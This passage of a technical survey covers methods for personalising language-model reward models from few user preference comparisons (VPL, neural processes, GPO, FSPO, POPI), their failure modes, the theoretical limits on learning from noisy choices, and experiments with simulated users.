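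Kim and Kim, however, tested values of β between 0.0000003 and 0.00003, which are far too small for this argument to apply. With two types of simulated user, the encoder collapsed at the smallest value but not at the middle one. They attribute the collapse to the way training progresses. Noisy comparisons and complicated texts make u unreliable, so the decoder learns to ignore it. The encoder then gets almost no training signal, because that signal depends on the decoder using u, and even a tiny penalty can pull μ to 0 and σ to 1. In the collapsed runs, the encoder's output carried some information at first and then drifted to these values. After that, replacing u with random noise barely changed the predictions.

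Kim and Kim also propose testing the encoder by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in all of a user's comparisons and running it again. For this imaginary opposite user, a working encoder reversed the signs of μ and left σ about the same, while a collapsed encoder gave the same output as for the original user. They also count how many of the numbers in u vary between users, but a high count does not show that u helps to predict choices. With two user types and the middle value of β, about 90% of the numbers varied, yet VPL's accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of a non-personalised reward model's.

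Swap-guided preference learning addresses this by adding a penalty unless μ reverses and σ stays the same when the choices are swapped. It also allows more complicated distributions than a normal one, and lets the decoder give u more influence when the evidence about the user is strong. With four user types, VPL collapsed at every β tested and predicted 57% of choices correctly, the same as one shared reward model, while the new method predicted about 62%. But the swap penalty doesn't guarantee that u captures personal taste. The imaginary opposite user also prefers wrong answers to correct ones, so an encoder could avoid the penalty by recording preferences that all real users share.

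Poddar and colleagues had obtained a large gain from VPL on simulated users built from the same source of ratings. Their test made collapse less likely, because they kept only comparisons on which the two types of user disagreed, so the text alone could not predict the choice. They also drew each user's examples from a fixed pool of 16 or 100 comparisons, which is easier to learn from than arbitrary examples. And they set β to 0, which turned off the penalty and undermines VPL's main attraction, its estimate of uncertainty. Without the penalty, nothing rewards a wide distribution, and the noise in u only makes predictions worse, so training pushes σ towards 0 however few examples there are. The successful tests of question selection came from robot simulations in which β varied between 0 and 1.

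VPL can also fail numerically. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports that in two simulated control tasks the encoder began to output "not a number" instead of the mean. The paper calls this posterior collapse too. A developer would notice this failure at once, but could more easily miss an ignored variable because the model still makes sensible predictions for the average user.

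### Conditioning on a set of examples

A network can learn to use examples without a hidden random variable. Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, adapt the neural process, a type of network that learns to predict a whole function from a few of its values. Here the function is the user's reward:

v = h₂( average of h₁(preferred, rejected) over the examples ), r(response) = g(response, v).

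All users share the networks h₁, h₂ and g, and only v depends on the user. In each training step, the system picks a user, feeds between 0 and 10 of their comparisons to h₁, and adjusts all three networks to make 20 of the user's other choices more probable. The average doesn't depend on the order of the examples and can take any number of them. Because training includes cases with no examples, the network learns a sensible default for a user who hasn't compared anything yet.

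Kobalczyk and colleagues first tried this on an artificial problem in which the options are numbers between 0 and 1. All users prefer larger numbers up to 0.5. Above 0.5, half the users prefer larger numbers and half prefer smaller ones. The two groups disagree on half of all random pairs, so a non-personalised model is right 75% of the time. Choices contain no noise, so a single comparison on which the groups disagree identifies the user's group. The chance of seeing no such comparison among n random ones is (1/2)ⁿ, so the best possible accuracy is 1 − 0.25 × (1/2)ⁿ.

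| Examples from the user | Neural process | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% | 75% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | over 99.9% |

The network needs about three examples to do as well as an ideal reader does with one. A likely reason is that it averages the examples. If one example out of five identifies the user, it gets a fifth of the weight, and h₂ has to recover its information from the average.

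A second version adapts the language model directly, without a separate reward model. A network takes the examples as input and outputs multipliers for some of the language model's internal values, so one shared model writes differently for different users. This version takes more memory, and Kobalczyk and colleagues trained it with at most six examples.

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) trains a separate transformer that takes the examples as input each time it makes a prediction, rather than compressing them into a single vector. The method, group preference optimisation (GPO), was designed for groups, such as survey respondents from one country, but a group may be a single person. Each example is the embedding of a question and an answer, joined to a score for how much the group favours that answer. For answers whose scores the transformer has to predict, the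 input contains a zero in place of the score.

In training, GPO draws a group, splits its data at random into examples and targets, and learns to predict the target scores. The transformer has no information about the order of the examples. Each target can attend to all the examples but not to the other targets, so the prediction for one answer doesn't depend on which others are in the batch. Attention also lets GPO give more weight to the examples that are relevant to each answer. When it predicts a view on immigration, it can rely on earlier answers about immigration and mostly disregard those about diet, which a fixed average can't do. But GPO has to learn what is relevant from only a few groups. Zhao and colleagues' two datasets contain 22 American demographic groups and 14 countries, and some of these have to be kept for testing.

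### Training a language model to read choices

GPO leaves the language model alone and trains a helper. Few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO), from Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, trains the language model itself to respond to a person's past choices when they appear in the prompt. This is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in its input without any change to its parameters. FSPO treats each user as a separate task and repeats these steps:

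1. Draw a training user.
2. Put several of the user's comparisons in the prompt, with their choices marked. Singh and colleagues mainly used four or eight.
3. Draw another comparison by the same user that isn't in the prompt.
4. Adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to write the response the user preferred there, and less likely to write the other.

The loss in the fourth step compares the model π with a frozen reference model. Let D be the choices in the prompt, x the new request, and y⁺ and y⁻ the preferred and rejected responses. Then

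h = log[ π(y⁺ | x, D) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − log[ π(y⁻ | x, D) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ], loss = (h − m)².

The margin h measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred response, and m is a target set by the developer. At m = 5, the loss is zero when the odds are e⁵, or about 148, times what they were under the reference model. The loss rises again if h exceeds m, so training on a single choice can't raise the odds indefinitely. FSPO can also use the loss of direct preference optimisation, −log σ(b·h) with a constant b, which is the Bradley–Terry loss with b·h as the difference in rewards. With either loss, the model is both the reward model and the policy, so it can generate personalised text without further training.

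Another approach takes less compute because it uses a language model without this training. The system stores a user's past choices, searches for those whose prompts most resemble the new request, and adds them to the prompt. This works with any model, and it can draw on a history much too long to fit in the prompt. But choices on a similar topic aren't always relevant evidence of taste. For a question about pensions, the search will return earlier choices about money, even if the clearest sign that the user hates jargon is a choice about gardening. An ordinary model may also copy the topic or wording of the examples and miss what distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones. FSPO's training penalises this, because the held-out choice is usually about a different topic. Singh and colleagues compared FSPO with untrained prompting on the same examples, without a search, and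 FSPO did considerably better with simulated users. The two approaches can be combined by using a search to select examples for a trained model.

A model trained with FSPO can also learn to ignore a user's examples if it can predict held-out choices from the text alone. Singh and colleagues therefore built a training set in which users disagree often, though not about everything. They also rewrote vague personas. If a persona didn't mention diet, the language model simulating that user might choose a vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next, so another model picked a preference and added it to the persona. After this change, the average entropy of the simulated choices, a measure of unpredictability that is 0.69 for a coin toss, fell from 0.64 to 0.13, which corresponds to picking the favoured response about 97% of the time.

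Clean data make the task easier to learn, but they also affect how much weight the model gives each answer. People in the retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices after three days, whereas users who pick their favourite 97% of the time would repeat about 94%. A model trained on such users has seen few careless choices, so it will probably give a surprising choice too much weight. In a factor model, the developer could correct this by strengthening the prior. FSPO has no such setting, so the developer would have to train it on noisier data.

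### Turning choices into a description

A model can also state its conclusions about a user in words. In an extension of FSPO, the model first writes a description of the user from the choices in the prompt, then answers the request using both the choices and the description. To train the first step, Singh and colleagues have the model write several descriptions of the same simulated user. They then train it with the usual loss to prefer descriptions closer in meaning to the user's actual persona. This training only works with simulated users, since real users have no correct description to compare against.

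*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to describe the user, without training that model or needing a correct description. The model proposes reasons for the user's past choices, and the system keeps the reasons that lead to correct predictions of those choices. The model then condenses them into a persona. Finally, the system selects the most informative past comparisons and adds them to the reward model's prompt with the persona, as evidence for it.

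Checking a reason against a user's choices is a weak test when there are few choices. A reason that has nothing to do with the user still has a one-in-two chance of matching a choice between two responses, and a one-in-eight chance of matching three such choices. If the model proposes ten such reasons independently, there is a 74% chance that at least one matches all three choices.

*POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write useful summaries of users. The model reads whatever is known about a user and writes a summary, which a second model, the generator, receives with each request. A summary is good if it makes the generator favour the responses the user actually preferred. The loss for each comparison in the training data is again −log σ(b·h), but with the summary in place of the choices D.

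POPI trains the writer with reinforcement learning because the writer outputs discrete words, which block the gradient of this loss from reaching it. The writer produces several summaries for the same user, each summary's reward is the negative of its loss, and training makes the summaries with above-average rewards more likely. The generator stays frozen during this stage, and a developer may fine-tune it afterwards on the finished summaries.

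Training on this reward alone could produce gibberish that happened to steer the generator well. A KL penalty keeps the writer close to its original way of writing, and Chen, Liu and colleagues found that it also made the summaries shorter. The summary doesn't depend on the next request, so the system can write it once and reuse it. A version that wrote a new summary for each request did little better.

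A user can read such a summary and correct it, and any language model can take it as input. VPL's u is a set of numbers that only the decoder trained with it can use. Testing a summary with several generators is also a good way to check it. If it improves predictions for one generator but not for others, it probably describes a quirk of that generator rather than a fact about the user. Chen, Liu and colleagues report that POPI's summaries transferred to other models, including commercial ones.

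### When a description goes beyond the evidence

Eight choices between two responses carry at most eight bits of information, enough to distinguish 256 kinds of user. A description of several paragraphs makes many more distinctions, and the additional ones come from the language model's assumptions about which traits go together. Any method needs such assumptions to learn from so few examples. A factor model expresses them as a prior whose strength is an explicit number, while a written description presents them with the same confidence as what the user revealed.

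In an example from Singh and colleagues, the simulated user is a 53-year-old travel blogger who likes spontaneous adventures, dark humour and traditional ways of learning. The model inferred from her choices that she "may also be someone who values environmental sustainability", citing her interest in eco-friendly home improvements and sustainable financial planning. By the end of the description, it called her "nature-loving". When asked about volunteering, the model recommended urban farming, conservation work and environmental education, based on her supposed affinity for sustainability. Her actual persona mentions neither the environment nor nature, and the reply left out her travel and writing. Within two steps, the model had treated a tentative guess as fact, although she might have picked the eco-friendly renovation because it was cheaper.

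The more uncertain statements a description makes about a person, the less likely it is to be entirely right. If it makes five independent statements and each has a 70% chance of being right, all five are right only about 17% of the time.

POPI rewards a summary for predicting the user's choices, whether or not it is true, so its summaries can still be false. "A retired nurse" might earn a high reward for a user who likes plain medical explanations but has never worked in a hospital. That summary would then mislead the generator on a question about pensions for health workers. More comparisons on varied topics would expose some of these errors, but if a user has made only eight choices, there may be none that do.

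One remedy is to write several descriptions. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues) has a model write a persona, turn it into a scoring rubric, and score responses with the rubric. The system repeats this several times for the same user and combines the scores. It also uses rubrics from similar users when the user's history is short. If seven of ten personas include a dislike of formality and three omit it, the combined score reflects some of that doubt, which a score from a single persona would not. All the personas can still share a mistaken assumption, because the same model wrote them.

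### Cost, uncertainty and very few examples

| Method | Work for a new user | Work for each later request | Uncertainty about the user | Likely failure with very few examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | One pass of the encoder | Add u to the reward model's input | A mean and a spread, if β is above 0 and the decoder uses u | Returns roughly the average user's rewards |
| Neural process | One pass of the encoder | Add v to the reward model's input | None in the version above | Dilutes the one informative answer |
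| GPO | Embed the examples | Read all the embeddings again | None about the user, only predicted scores | Treats the user like the nearest training group |
| FSPO | None | Read all the comparisons in the prompt | None stated | Takes a careless answer at face value |
| SynthesizeMe | Many calls to a language model | Read the persona and selected comparisons | Only what the wording conveys | Keeps a reason that fitted by luck |
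| POPI | Write one summary | Read the summary | Only what the wording conveys | Fills gaps with stereotypes |

VPL's encoder takes one pass, so *POPI* is wrong to include it among the earlier methods it criticises for needing a separate optimisation for each user. Factor models do need one, but this hardly matters, since a computer fits five or six weights almost instantly. The amount of text the model has to read matters more. With FSPO, eight comparisons between 150-word responses put at least 2,400 words in front of every request, and the model must process them each time unless the system stores the results. For this reason, Singh and colleagues had to use unusually short responses in their training data. A 100-word summary avoids most of this processing, but a model has to write it first, and whatever it leaves out is lost.

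Of these methods, VPL represents uncertainty most explicitly, but its published language results on helpfulness and honesty come from runs with the penalty behind that representation turned off. The other methods can show uncertainty in their predictions. A well-trained network that has seen two contradictory answers should predict probabilities nearer to 50%. It can learn this only if its training users contradicted themselves about as often as real users do.

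The number of examples per user in training also affects how a method handles users with few or no examples. Kobalczyk and colleagues included users with no examples in training, and their network matched the non-personalised baseline for such users. GPO always had at least one example in training, so its behaviour with none is undefined in practice, and a developer would need to supply a default. FSPO can accept a single comparison but may not benefit from it. In Singh and colleagues' simulations, FSPO with four or fewer examples did no better than what appears to be the same training without any of the user's choices. It did clearly better only with eight.

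## Mathematical limits on learning new users and new profiles

FSPO may need about eight examples because of how it was trained, or because the examples contain so little information. Information theory limits how much any method could learn from them. Eight choices can distinguish 256 profiles only if the user never makes a mistake and each question splits the remaining profiles in half.

### How much a noisy answer can reveal

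Suppose a user gives the opposite of their true preference a quarter of the time. An ideal question leaves one bit of uncertainty about the answer. Someone who already knew the user's true preference would still be unsure, because the answer might be a slip, and this leftover uncertainty is 0.81 bits. Only the other 0.19 bits tell the system about the user. For an error rate e, the most that one answer can reveal is

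1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits.

| Error rate | Bits per answer, at most | Bits from eight answers | Answers needed for eight bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 5.7 | 12 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 4.2 | 16 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 2.2 | 29 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 1.5 | 43 |

At a 25% error rate, eight answers provide about 1.5 bits, not quite enough to tell three equally likely profiles apart. The 20% row fits the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* if every choice in that retest was equally noisy.

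These figures assume that errors are independent and equally likely on every question. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, errors are more likely when the two responses have closer rewards, and a 25% error rate corresponds to a reward difference of 1.1. The limit applies even if the system chooses each question based on earlier answers, but most answers reveal much less. If 90% of people would favour the same response, an answer with a 25% error rate reveals only 0.07 bits. A user can reveal more than the limit by giving a richer answer, such as a rewrite of the draft.

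The limit also applies only to what the answers add to existing knowledge, which is why a good prior helps so much when data are scarce. Suppose there are 256 profiles, but 90% of users are spread evenly over four of them. A new user's profile then has about 3.1 bits of uncertainty instead of 8, and the minimum number of answers at a 25% error rate falls from 43 to 17.

The saving is an average across users, and learning is slower for those with rare profiles. In this population, each common profile starts out about 567 times as probable as each rare one. An answer on which two profiles disagree changes the odds between them by a factor of three, but in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. A user with a rare profile therefore needs to give about 12 such answers, on average, before the system assigns their profile the same probability as a given common one.

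### Learning the population from scarce data

The system has to learn the prior from other users, who also gave few answers each, and adding more users doesn't always make up for that. Suppose each person compares responses A and B once, and 55% choose A. In one population, everybody picks A 55% of the time, and the average reward difference is 0.20 in favour of A. In another, 90% of people pick A 61% of the time and the other 10% pick it 1% of the time. The average difference is then 0.06 in favour of B, because a few people strongly dislike A. Even a million users who each answered once would produce the same data in both cases, yet a prior centred on the average user would favour A in the first population and B in the second.

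Asking everyone twice would distinguish these two populations, but it would not distinguish every such pair. With d repeated comparisons per user, the data depend only on the first d moments of the distribution of choice probabilities (its mean, its mean square and so on). *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* uses this to construct two populations that d comparisons per user cannot distinguish, even though their average preferences are opposite.

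Shared components can be just as hard to learn. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) considers users who, as in PAL-A, each have an ideal point in a d-dimensional space and prefer whichever item is closer to it. All users share the same unknown distance measure. If each user makes at most d comparisons and the items have no special arrangement, even infinitely many users reveal nothing about this measure, even if they report exactly how strong each preference is. This is because each user's ideal point has d unknown coordinates, which can be chosen to fit that user's answers under any distance measure.

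### Why more weights need more answers

PAL avoids this problem by restricting users to mixtures of K prototypes, so that each person adds only K weights to estimate. Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee for unseen users of PAL-A. Let D be the length of the embedding, N the number of training users and n the number of answers from each user, including the new one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the new user's expected extra loss is at most

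√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/n).

"Extra" means compared with the best model of the same kind that has perfect knowledge of each user's weights. The first term arises because the shared distance and prototypes were learned from only N people, and the second because the new user has given only n answers. Doubling the number of prototypes therefore doubles the number of answers needed to keep the second term constant. Halving that term takes four times as many answers. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier result for seen users without prototypes, in which the number of answers needed per user grows with D instead of K.

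The guarantee makes several assumptions:

- The shared mapping is linear.
- Each comparison uses two random items, drawn uniformly from the surface of a sphere.
- The new user comes from the same population as the training users.
- Training finds the best possible fit.

The constants are also large. The loss lies between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. With K = 5, and a loss that changes by at most one unit per unit of reward, the second term falls below 1 only after 45 answers. With an embedding of just 64 numbers, the first term needs about 1.8 million training users to fall below 1. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, 40 answers were enough for new users to do about as well as users seen in training. The theorem therefore shows how the requirement grows, but it is a poor guide to how many questions a developer should ask.

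The same growth appears in older work on ranking a fixed list of items. *Preference Completion* (2015) shows that if the table of users' preferences has rank r, about r(1 + items/users) comparisons per user are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 users, 1,000 films and a rank of 5, this is about 5.5 comparisons per user. Replacing the films with a million possible responses raises the number to 505.

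Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, study general components, which can be neural networks, and measure success by the responses the new user would receive. They freeze the components learned from N training users, fit K weights to the new user's n answers, and choose a policy that does well under the least favourable reward function still consistent with the data. Compared with a target policy, such as the best one for that user, the loss of reward is at most proportional to

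C × √( K·S/(N·n) + K/n ).

Here S measures how flexible the model is in training, and C is larger if the comparisons include few responses like those the target policy would write. With enough training data, the second term dominates and the loss shrinks as √(K/n). Park and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form. When K is above 6 and n is large enough, no method can guarantee a loss smaller than a constant times √(K/n) on some problems.

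For linear components, however, S grows with the number of training users, so the first term does not vanish. The upper bound becomes proportional to K/√n, which leaves a gap between the two bounds. Going from 6 components to 12 would multiply the number of answers needed by between two and four. The extra factor in the upper bound comes from the training data, because the theorem assumes that training users gave as few answers as the new one.

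Park and colleagues assume that every user's true reward is a weighted sum of the same K components, that the model can represent those components, and that the training users' weights are spread fairly evenly over all K directions. They also assume that two sets of components that give nearly the same rewards are the same up to a rotation, and that there is enough data to estimate how the component scores vary together. The constants in the bound grow with the size of the rewards, because a user who almost always picks the same response reveals little about how much they prefer it. If rewards lie between −2 and 2, the bound multiplies √(K/n) by up to about 57.

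Some methods relax the assumption of shared components. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets users differ in a small set of changes to the reward model's parameters. Its guarantee includes an error term that depends on how much users' preferences differ.

### Whether the training users are diverse enough

The assumption that weights are evenly spread concerns the training users, so if it fails, a developer can't fix the problem by asking the new user more questions. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, centres the theory on diversity, partly to explain why personalised methods beat non-personalised baselines in some studies but not others.

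Kang uses the factor model and assumes that users' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to more than two responses. In each round, a user from a fixed group arrives with a prompt, the system samples some responses, and the user picks one. The system then refits all the components and weights and shifts its policy towards responses that score well. It never explores deliberately. Kang measures performance by regret, which is the true reward of the user's best response minus that of the response the model ranks first, summed over all rounds.

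To define diversity, Kang compares the true model with alternatives that have almost the same user weights but different components. Some of these alternatives would recommend the wrong response to somebody. The condition requires that, for all of them, the change in components makes a noticeable difference to the rewards of actual users, so that their choices can expose the error. If v is a change in the component scores of a response, a user with weights w experiences it as a reward change of w · v. The average squared change over users is

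vᵀGv, where G is the average of w wᵀ over users.

If G has full rank, this is positive for every nonzero v, which means that no direction leaves every user indifferent. Kang proves that full rank is sufficient for the diversity condition. Full rank requires at least K users with linearly independent weight vectors. A thousand users with the same tastes would give G a rank of one.

When the condition holds, total regret stays below a fixed constant however long the system runs, and the chance that the model still ranks a wrong response first for some users falls exponentially with the number of rounds. When the condition fails, Kang's second theorem applies to any method that keeps sampling responses roughly as the original model would. It gives a lower bound on worst-case regret that grows without limit as log T, where T is the number of rounds. The bound doubles between a thousand rounds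 and a million.

These rates are much better than √(K/n) because Kang assumes a clear gap in reward between each user's best response and the next best. Once the error in every estimated reward is below half the gap, the response with the highest estimated reward is the best one and regret is zero, even if the weights are still slightly wrong. With language models, the second-best response is often the best one with a word changed, so a uniform gap requires treating such responses as the same.

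A fixed constant can also be large. In Kang's simulation, ten users with ten components made 400,000 choices in all, and regret did level off. But the last wrong recommendation came after about 103,000, 225,000 and 380,000 choices in the three settings, which is more than 10,000 choices per user even in the fastest setting.

The lower bound has a more serious problem, because its assumptions appear to rule out the case it describes. Suppose nobody in the group cares about one component. A model that gets this component wrong still recommends the right response to everyone, so it causes no regret. If users give the component tiny weights instead, the error changes their rewards only slightly, and the gap keeps their best response the same. A lemma in Kang's appendix generalizes this argument by showing that, under the theorem's other assumptions, any model that recommends a wrong response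 also fits the group's choices worse by at least a fixed margin. Another of Kang's theorems shows that such a margin exists exactly when the diversity condition holds, so the condition can't fail while the other assumptions hold. A logarithmic lower bound may exist under weaker assumptions, but this proof does not establish one.

The main theorems also assume a finite set of returning users and a model that contains the true rewards. They cover users already in the data, for whom an unused component is harmless, but a new user may care about that component.

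### A preference that no training user had

Suppose three components determine how people judge replies: brevity, formality and religious consolation. The training set has three types of user in equal numbers, with weights (2, 1, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (1, −2, 0). Averaging w wᵀ over them gives

| | Brevity | Formality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 2 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Formality | −1/3 | 2 | 0 |
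| Religion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row of zeros means G has rank two. Religious content never affects a training user's choice, so a model that scores it correctly fits the data no better than one that ignores it. We assume training learns brevity and formality but not religion.

A new user has weights (0, 0, 2). They compare two replies of equal length and formality, only one of which mentions faith, and choose that one with probability σ(2) = 88%. The two replies have identical learned component scores, so z = (0, 0), and the model predicts σ(w · z) = σ(0) = 50% whatever weights w it gives the user.

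More answers of this kind don't help. Each comparison moves the estimated weights in the direction of z, so when z is (0, 0), the weights stay at their prior values even after 10,000 answers. If the comparisons also differ in length and formality, but independently of religion, the estimated weights converge to zero. The model then implies with near certainty that the user is indifferent to every feature it includes, and its prediction is still 50%. Choosing better questions doesn't help either. PReF selects pairs that differ in its learned components, so it would never choose a pair because the responses differ in religion.

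The result can look better if religion is correlated with a known component. Suppose the religious reply is also the longer one in 80% of pairs that are otherwise alike. The model can then infer that the user dislikes brevity, and if it always predicts the longer reply, it is right 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 73% of the time. Its accuracy would be similar on held-out comparisons from the same source. But when the user asks about a tax form, they will get a needlessly long answer, even though they have no preference for long replies.

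PAL, like LoRe, has an even tighter limit. It cannot represent users outside the region spanned by its prototypes, even if they care only about familiar qualities. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest learning new prototypes continually as users arrive.

All of this is consistent with PAL's guarantee, which applies to an average over new users drawn from the training population. If one person in a thousand cares mainly about religion, serving that person badly hardly changes the average. The guarantee is also relative to the best model with K prototypes, which may leave out the same rare preference if K is small.

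The developer can address this by letting the components change. If the pretrained embedding distinguishes religious replies from secular ones, the developer can fit an extra component to the new user's own choices. That means estimating perhaps thousands of numbers instead of a few weights, so shared components no longer reduce the number of examples needed for this part of the user's taste. Collecting comparisons from more varied people requires fewer from each user, provided that the responses they compare differ in the relevant way.

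### Separating preferences from mistakes

All these results assume that users tend to choose what they actually prefer, and that their errors are random. The way the developer collects the data determines how far these assumptions can be tested.

Suppose people split evenly between two responses and the records don't show who chose what. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that we cannot tell from such data which of three situations produced the split. Everyone might be choosing inconsistently, half might firmly prefer one response and half the other, or nobody might have a preference and the form forced them to pick one. Personalisation helps only in the second situation, and we cannot identify it however many anonymous choices we collect.

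Asking the same people twice separates stable differences from noise. Suppose half the population picks A 80% of the time and the other half picks it 20% of the time. Two people chosen at random disagree 50% of the time, while one person disagrees with their own earlier answer 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If everyone were tossing a coin, both rates would be 50%. Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between the two rates, here 18 percentage points, is exactly half the variance between people in their average answer, when the two choices count as +1 and −1. Letting people abstain shows how many have no preference. These calculations apply to one question at a time, so they need many respondents for each comparison. Even so, a small calibration set could show a developer whether there is anything to personalise.

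Repeating the question doesn't expose a mistake that a person makes every time. Suppose a user sees many pairs of answers to tax questions. One answer in each pair is confident but contains a wrong figure, and the other is hesitant but correct. The user picks the confident one 75% of the time. Several combinations of preference and behaviour predict this equally well:

| How the user chooses | Reward of the confident answer minus the correct one | Predicted choice of the confident answer |
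|---|---|---|
| Usually picks what they prefer | +1.1 | 75% |
| Usually picks what they like less | −1.1 | 75% |
| Follows the tone, whatever they prefer | Any value | 75% |

The second row is absurd, but the third is quite plausible. The user may want correct figures and mistake a confident tone for a sign of accuracy. An assistant that assumes the choices show what the user wants will then give this user more errors stated with confidence.

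Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, prove a general version of this point. They model behaviour as the result of a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns rewards into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so observing the behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. They also show that choosing the simplest combination, as scientists do with other theories, doesn't solve the problem, because some useless combinations are about as simple as any that fit. In one of them, the person wants exactly what they do and never errs, which takes much less to describe than a realistic account of their values and biases.

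The usual reply is that a preference model can combine behaviour with assumptions about how humans choose, as people do when they interpret each other. Bradley–Terry, for example, assumes that people are more likely to choose the response they prefer, which excludes the last two rows of the table. A developer could also measure the errors people make when their goal is known, such as finding the correct tax figure, and assume that they make similar errors elsewhere. Or the system could point out the wrong figure and ask the user to choose again. If the user switches, the original choice was probably a mistake.

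Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion still holds under this reply, because each remedy adds an assumption that choices can't justify. Even asking the user again assumes that an informed choice better reflects what they want than an uninformed one. Few people would dispute that assumption when the choice involves a wrong tax figure. It is harder to decide whether someone who enjoys flattering feedback on their writing has a preference that the assistant should satisfy or a weakness that it should not exploit. Held-out accuracy can't settle the question, because every row of the table predicts the same choices.

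## Experiments with simulated users

Nobody can fully check an inferred profile of a real person, because choices alone don't show exactly what the person wants. With a simulated user, the researcher writes the true profile and can compare the inferred one with it, or give the assistant the true profile to see how well it does with perfect knowledge. Examples from simulated users are also cheap. Singh and colleagues generated about 1.4 million comparisons for their experiments with FSPO, and cite an estimate that judgments from a language model cost a fiftieth of what crowdworkers charge. The researcher can also set how much users disagree, and so test a method both when personalisation could help a lot and when it could help only a little.

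### Personas and mixtures of reward models

Most simulated users are language models playing a persona. The model reads a description of a person, a prompt and two responses, and picks the response that person would prefer. The description can be several paragraphs long or just an instruction to prefer concise and formal responses. Language models often favour whichever response comes first, so researchers usually show each pair in both orders. Shenfeld and colleagues average the two verdicts, while Singh and colleagues discard the pair if the two differ.

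PersonalLLM simulates users with reward models instead of role-play. Zollo and colleagues collected 10,402 open-ended prompts, had eight strong language models answer each one, and scored every answer with ten reward models. Each simulated user is a set of ten non-negative weights that sum to one, and prefers the answer with the highest weighted score. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how evenly they are spread. In the main experiments α is 0.05. If we draw a reward model twice at random in proportion to such a user's weights, we get the same one both times in 70% of cases on average, so a typical user mostly follows one reward model. A higher α spreads the weights more evenly, which also makes users more alike.

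Zollo and colleagues built users this way because they thought personas disagreed too little. In a population of 1,000 PersonalLLM users, one answer won a majority of the votes on only about half of the prompts, compared with nearly 90% for 1,000 personas. On about 60% of prompts, at least five of the eight answers were somebody's favourite, compared with about 30% for the personas. However, the personas were simulated by giving instructions to one of the ten reward models, which was trained to score responses, not to play roles. A capable language model might have produced more varied choices.

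More disagreement doesn't make simulated users more realistic, so Zollo and colleagues gave theirs opinion-survey questions and compared the spread of answers with that of the American public. The simulated users scored 0.839, where 1 is a perfect match, which was higher than every language model in an earlier study. But ada, a small early model from OpenAI, scored about 0.82 for several demographic groups, so a high score doesn't require much understanding of people. The score also compares whole populations, so it could be high even if no real person shared any simulated user's combination of opinions. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their users represent human behaviour faithfully. They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that includes 120 breeds of dog. Few people need software to distinguish that many breeds, but methods that improved on ImageNet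 also improved in practical use.

### FSPO on education levels and general questions

Singh and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to read a user's past choices in its prompt. They always compared its responses with those of the original Llama model, which had no information about the user. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read the user's true description and chose the response that suited the user better. A win rate of 50% therefore means no improvement over the original model.

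In the education task, the assistant must explain a topic, such as how beaches form, at the user's level. The easy version has five kinds of user, from an elementary-school pupil to an expert. The hard version has 550 users whose knowledge varies by subject, so a doctoral student in computer science may need a simple explanation of biology. The task with general questions has 1,500 personas, 30 for each combination of age, region and gender. Some questions suit anybody, such as what to do at the weekend, and others suit people with a particular trait, such as those about retirement. The main results on general questions use eight comparisons from each user, and both the users and the questions are new to the model.

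| Method | Education, 5 levels | Education, 550 users | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with the user's choices in the prompt | 92.4% | 81.4% | 63.2% |
| Model trained to imitate preferred responses, with choices in the prompt | 91.2% | 82.9% | 62.8% |
| VPL | not tested | not tested | 67.3% |
| Preference training on everyone's choices | not tested | not tested | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 97.8% | 91.8% | 82.6% |
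| FSPO with an inferred description | not tested | not tested | 90.3% |
| Original model given the true persona | not tested | not tested | 90.9% |

The education results show that some profiles are easy to infer. Telling five levels apart takes only 2.3 bits, and the level is obvious from almost any explanation the user preferred. The original model could do well by copying the style of the examples, and it won 92.4% of contests without any training. FSPO's advantage was larger with the 550 users, for whom an example on one subject is less useful for predicting preferences on the next.

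On general questions, a non-personalised baseline, trained on everyone's choices but apparently not shown any of the user's own, raised the win rate from 50% to 72.4%. FSPO added another 10 points, so about two-thirds of its improvement over the original model needed no knowledge of the individual. VPL did worse than the non-personalised baseline.

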